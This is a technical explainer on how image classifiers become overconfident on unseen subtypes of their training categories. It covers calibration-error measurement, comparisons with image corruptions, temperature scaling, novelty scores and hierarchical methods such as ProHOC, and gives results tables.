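
### How calibration error works

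A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. To measure how far a classifier is from this, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

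where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and gets 54 right, which is 90%. It is 70% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its confidence is off by 5 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

Without bins, errors in opposite directions could cancel out. If the classifier got 32 of the 40 right, the second bin would be underconfident by 10 points. Average confidence (85%) and overall accuracy (86%) would then differ by only 1 point, but the calibration error would still be 7 points.

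Su and colleagues calculated calibration error using 15 bins of equal width. On IN-25, 80% of the predictions for seen subtypes and 50% of those for unseen ones fell in the top bin, so the position of the bin edges could have affected the result. The researchers repeated the calculation with the same number of predictions in each bin, and the difference in calibration error between seen and unseen subtypes never changed by more than 0.7 points.

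### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

ResNet-50's accuracy on IN-25 fell by 30.3 points on unseen subtypes, to 61%, but its average confidence fell by only 11.2 points, to 82%. Its calibration error rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on four tests and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Confidence is in per cent, and the other figures are in percentage points.

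| Test | Accuracy gap | Seen confidence | Unseen confidence | Seen calibration error | Unseen calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 39.9 | 90.9 | 78.5 | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| IN-25 | 30.3 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 32.4 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 4.5 | 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 38.6 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| iNat-25 | 12.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 10.3 | 19.3 |

Across all the networks and tests, confidence fell by 2 to 16 points and calibration error rose by 5 to 28. This rise, called the calibration gap, was smallest on iNat-25, where accuracy also fell least. Newer designs did not have smaller gaps. ViT-B/16 had the largest gap on IN-25 and Living-17, and ConvNeXt-T had the largest on Nonliving-26.

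When a network is overconfident in nearly every bin, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The calibration gap is then the accuracy gap minus the fall in confidence. For ResNet-50 on IN-25, this gives 30.3 − 11.2 = 19.1 points, and the measured gap is 19.2. The calibration gap is therefore part of the lost accuracy rather than a separate problem.

Wrong labels could explain a few points of the calibration gap on IN-25, because a confident correct answer counts as a confident error when the picture is mislabelled. But the BREEDS tasks divide ImageNet-1K classes at random, so their labels should be equally accurate for seen and unseen subtypes, and ResNet-50's calibration gap was larger on those tasks than on IN-25.

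#### Can confidence still sort right answers from wrong ones?

Some users need only the order of the confidence scores, for example to send the least certain tenth of pictures to a person. A standard measure of the quality of that order is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is chance. ResNet-50's AUROC on IN-25 fell from 0.931 on seen subtypes to 0.783 on unseen ones.

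Su and colleagues also calculated the error rate when the network classifies only the pictures it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. This average rose from 1.1% on seen subtypes to 19.6% on unseen ones, but much of that increase reflects the network's lower accuracy on unseen subtypes. If confidence did not help separate correct answers from wrong ones, the averages would equal the overall error rates, 9.0% and 39.3%. Selecting by confidence therefore cut the average error rate by a factor of eight on seen subtypes but only by half on unseen ones.

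### Earlier evidence from failure detection

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) reported some calibration errors on unseen subtypes in an appendix to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Their paper is mainly about failure detection, which means using a confidence score to filter out a classifier's wrong answers. Su and colleagues later wrote that, as far as they knew, calibration on unseen subtypes was unexplored.

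A ResNet-50 trained on Entity-13, the broadest BREEDS task, was 92.7% accurate on seen subtypes and 63.6% accurate on unseen ones. Its calibration error rose from 3 to 22 points, and its AUROC for sorting right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.938 to 0.780. These figures are very close to the 2026 results on IN-25, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one research group's training recipe.

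A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached 75.9% accuracy on the unseen subtypes, but its calibration error still rose from 2 to 21 points. ImageNet contains those subtypes, so even a network that had been trained on them before fine-tuning could be badly overconfident about them afterward.

The CIFAR-100 test withheld one random subtype from each broad category. It left out "vehicles 2" because it overlaps with "vehicles 1". VGG-13, an older convolutional network, scored 56.5% on the withheld subtypes, with a calibration error of 27 points. The figures for ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures appear to come from a network that names all 100 classes, so they can't be used as this test's accuracy or calibration error on seen subtypes.

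Jaeger and colleagues also checked whether other scores could replace plain confidence. They tried 12 scores on the Entity-13 ResNet-50, including some from networks with extra training to predict their own errors. On unseen subtypes, all 12 had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.79, and plain confidence scored 0.78.

### Damaged pictures lower confidence more

Networks usually become overconfident when test images differ from training images, and unseen subtypes might be another case of this. To find out, Su and colleagues compared unseen subtypes with the 15 image corruptions from ImageNet-C. They made the comparison at equal accuracy loss, because a corruption that reduces accuracy more will normally lower confidence more too.

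1. Apply every corruption, at each of its five severities, to the test pictures of seen subtypes.
2. Measure how much accuracy and confidence ResNet-50 loses each time.
3. For each corruption, estimate the severity that would cost as much accuracy as the unseen subtypes do. If severity 2 cost 25 points and severity 3 cost 35, for instance, a loss of 30 points would lie halfway between them.
4. Read off the loss of confidence at that severity, and average over the corruptions.

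A corruption counted only if its five severities spanned the required loss. The table gives the average confidence lost, in points.

| Test | Corruptions included | Lost to corruption | Lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNat-25 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

For the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on corrupted images and 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. The result for iNat-25 is the least certain because most corruptions, even at their mildest, lowered accuracy too much for this comparison.

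The difference may come from how a network computes its probabilities. They depend on how far one category's score exceeds the others, not on whether the picture closely resembles any training image. Blur can weaken the evidence for every category, which brings the scores together and lowers confidence. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar wild cat shows clear fur, whiskers and ears, which may be strong evidence for "cat" even though the right answer is "big cat".

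The experiment used one architecture, trained from scratch, and the contrast between unseen subtypes and corruption nearly disappears with pretraining. Su and colleagues calculated how much confidence ResNet-50 lost on IN-25 for each point of accuracy it lost. Without pretraining, it lost 0.37 points of confidence on unseen subtypes and 0.76 on corrupted images. With a frozen backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the figures were 0.52 and 0.56. The 0.76 is higher than the ratio of roughly 0.6 calculated from the table, where confidence fell by 18.6 points and accuracy by about 30, and Su and colleagues do not explain the difference. The conclusion that networks react to corruption but not to new subtypes therefore applies mainly to networks trained from scratch on broad labels.

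### Overconfidence is greatest where few subtypes were seen

ResNet-50's overconfidence on IN-25 varied as much between categories as its accuracy did. Its calibration error on unseen subtypes was 2 points for dogs (117 seen subtypes), 60 points for bears (two seen subtypes) and 81 points for big cats (three seen subtypes). Across all 25 categories, the model tended to be less overconfident on unseen subtypes when the category had more seen ones (rank correlation −0.82).

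The number of seen subtypes is only a rough guide to calibration error, though. Beverages and fungi each had one seen subtype, but their calibration errors on unseen subtypes were 33 and 56 points. Accepting predictions only for the better-covered half of the categories would still reduce average overconfidence from 21.6 points to 10.2. Su and colleagues found no measure that could identify which individual categories would fail.

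In the controlled experiment, increasing the number of seen subtypes from one to four reduced calibration error on unseen subtypes from 32.5 to 25.8 points, a modest improvement given that accuracy rose by nearly 20 points. Together, these results imply that average confidence rose from about 59% to 72%, matching most of the gain in accuracy. Going from one subtype to two raised accuracy by 9.8 points but hardly changed calibration error.

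### Recalibrating after training

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the category scores $s_j$ by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}}.$$

If $T$ is above 1, the probabilities become more even and confidence falls. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 79% when $T = 1$ and 49% when $T = 3$. The prediction stays the same because the same class still has the highest score.

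Su and colleagues chose $T$ using separate pictures of seen subtypes. They also tried vector scaling, a more flexible method that adjusts each category's score separately. The table shows ResNet-50's calibration errors in points.

| Test | Seen, before | Seen, temperature | Unseen, before | Unseen, temperature | Unseen, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
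| Living-17 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNat-25 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Temperature scaling helped on every test but left a calibration error of 17.8 points on the unseen subtypes of IN-25. The network was only slightly overconfident on the seen subtypes of IN-25, so they needed only a small correction ($T = 1.2$). The method worked best on iNat-25, where the network was clearly overconfident even on seen species, and a larger correction ($T = 1.65$) helped on both seen and unseen species.

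A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes, usually between 2 and 3, reduced their calibration error to between 2 and 5 points. But fitting it requires labelled pictures of those subtypes, which could be used for training instead. The same temperature also makes the network underconfident on seen subtypes, with a calibration error of about 10 points, so a user would have to know which pictures show unseen subtypes and apply it only to those.

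Su and colleagues add that changing the temperature cannot improve the sorting of right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. That is always true only with two categories. With three, for example, a picture with scores of 3, 1.8 and −10 has a confidence of 77% at $T = 1$, while one with scores of 3, 1 and 1 has a confidence of 79%. At $T = 3$ the order reverses, with 59% for the first picture and 49% for the second. Temperature could therefore change the sorting a little, but there is no reason to expect it to restore what the network loses on unseen subtypes.

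### Flagging unfamiliar pictures

If software could detect unseen subtypes, it could apply a higher temperature to them or flag them for review. Su and colleagues tried three scores that researchers use to detect pictures outside all known categories. The first is the classifier's confidence, and the second, the energy score, combines the raw scores of all the categories. A picture is treated as unfamiliar if its confidence is low or its raw scores are low overall. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a picture's features are from the average features of the nearest category, allowing for how much those features normally vary.

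AUROC here is the probability that a random picture of an unseen subtype scores as more unfamiliar than a random picture of a seen one.

| Test | Low confidence | Energy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.453 |
| Living-17 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.456 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.463 |
| iNat-25 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.473 |

An AUROC of 0.72 is well above chance but not much use in practice. On the three ImageNet-based tests, a confidence threshold that flags 5% of pictures of seen subtypes as low-confidence flags only 12% to 16% of pictures of unseen ones. If 100 pictures in every 1,000 showed unseen subtypes, that threshold would flag about 14 of them along with 45 pictures of seen subtypes.

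The network makes more mistakes on unseen subtypes, and this alone might have explained why low confidence helped identify them. To check, the researchers recalculated the AUROC using only pictures that the network had classified correctly. It fell by at most 0.04, so confidence depends weakly on novelty itself.

Feature distance did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues suggest that training on broad labels gives all the subtypes in a category similar features, so an unseen subtype's features fall among those of the seen ones. This would also explain how a network can correctly label a new breed as a dog without showing any sign that the breed is new.

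#### What pretraining changes

With the frozen ImageNet-1K backbone, feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.75 on IN-25, up from 0.45. The calibration gap fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points, mainly because confidence dropped by 14.5 points on unseen subtypes instead of 11.2. ImageNet-1K training teaches the backbone to separate 1,000 classes, so its features probably keep details that distinguish an unfamiliar bird from the familiar ones.

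Training ResNet-50 on subtype labels and then freezing it changed the calibration gap on the BREEDS tasks by less than half a point. Freezing and a small number of finer labels are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

However, the pretrained backbone had probably been trained on the test pictures of seen subtypes. That alone could make them easier to tell apart from pictures of unseen subtypes, which would inflate the 0.75.

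### Answering with a less specific label

Another option is to let the classifier vary how specific its labels are. It could output "poodle" when it recognises the breed, "dog" when the animal seems to be a new breed, and "animal" when even "dog" is uncertain. Researchers call this hierarchical novelty detection. The correct label for a new subtype is its nearest ancestor among the known labels.

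The main difficulty is training a network to answer "new kind of cat" without pictures of new cats. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, combined two solutions. (This is a different team from the one that studied surgical fine-tuning.)

- **Top-down.** A separate classifier at each branching point chooses among the branches below it. It also trains on pictures that belong elsewhere in the hierarchy, for which it should give every branch the same probability. At test time, the method starts at the top, follows the most probable branch, and stops where the probabilities are nearly even.
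- **Leave-one-out.** Each ancestor gets an extra label for new members. During training, the method temporarily removes "Persian cat" from the list and uses the Persian cat pictures as examples of "new cat". When it removes all cats, the same pictures become examples of "new animal".

The combined method feeds the top-down probabilities into the leave-one-out model. The researchers tested a frozen ResNet-101, pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, on 50 pictures from each of about 16,000 other ImageNet classes. They excluded classes directly above or below the known ones, which removes some of the overlap that affects the ImageNet-22K hold-out test.

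Setting the method to answer "new" more often improves its results on new classes but lowers them on known ones. At a setting that gave 50% accuracy on known classes, it found exactly the right ancestor for 18.8% of pictures of new classes, compared with 10.9% for an older method. With 1,396 possible answers, that is far above chance, but the method was still wrong about four times out of five. On two smaller collections, it scored 53.6% for animals and 43.3% for birds.

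#### A separate network for each level

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, trained one ordinary network for each level of the hierarchy. A network that separates cats from dogs can rely on features common to all cats, while one that separates breeds needs finer details that a new breed may lack. The method multiplies the probabilities along each path:

$$P(\text{new cat} \mid x) = P(\text{cat} \mid x)\; P(\text{no known breed} \mid \text{cat}, x).$$

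It estimates the last factor from the breed-level network. The estimate rises if that network spreads its probability evenly over the known cat breeds or assigns much of it to other animals.

ProHOC then picks the label with the smallest expected distance from the true label, counted in steps through the hierarchy. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for Persian, 35% for Siamese and 25% for an unseen breed of cat, whose correct label is "cat". The two known breeds are two steps apart, and each is one step from "cat". The expected distance is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95 steps for "Persian" and 0.75 for "cat", so ProHOC answers "cat" even though "Persian" is the most probable label.

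The table compares ProHOC with a network that always gives the most specific label and therefore never gets a new class exactly right. All figures weight each class equally.

| Collection | Known classes, always specific (%) | Known classes, ProHOC (%) | New classes, ProHOC (%) | Distance for new classes, always specific → ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of ImageNet | 79.7 | 62.5 | 30.3 | 2.12 → 1.45 |
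| iNaturalist | 72.4 | 57.7 | 35.6 | 2.23 → 1.10 |
| Aircraft | 84.7 | 78.0 | 22.7 | 2.00 → 1.21 |

These accuracies are not comparable with the 60.7% that ResNet-50 scored on unseen subtypes of IN-25, because a hold-out test requires only the broad category, while ProHOC also has to choose the right level of the hierarchy. They are not comparable with the 18.8% from 2018 either, because the classes and the accuracy on known classes differ. Wallin and colleagues also rearranged the ImageNet hierarchy by appearance, and they warn that the approach can't work well where related classes don't look alike.

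Most of the errors come from choosing the wrong level. When given the correct level, the networks classified new classes with 75.9% accuracy for iNaturalist and 67.6% for aircraft. Unrelated pictures were much easier to spot, and the aircraft version rejected 78% to 94% of them in three tests.

Whether the method is worth using depends on how often new classes appear. On the ImageNet collection, it loses 17.2 points on known classes and gains 30.3 on new ones, so it would give more exactly right answers only if new classes made up over 36% of the pictures. Its average distance from the truth would be smaller once new classes made up about 17%. On iNaturalist and aircraft, its average distance was smaller even for known classes, because a general answer like "beetle" is closer to the truth than the wrong species of beetle.
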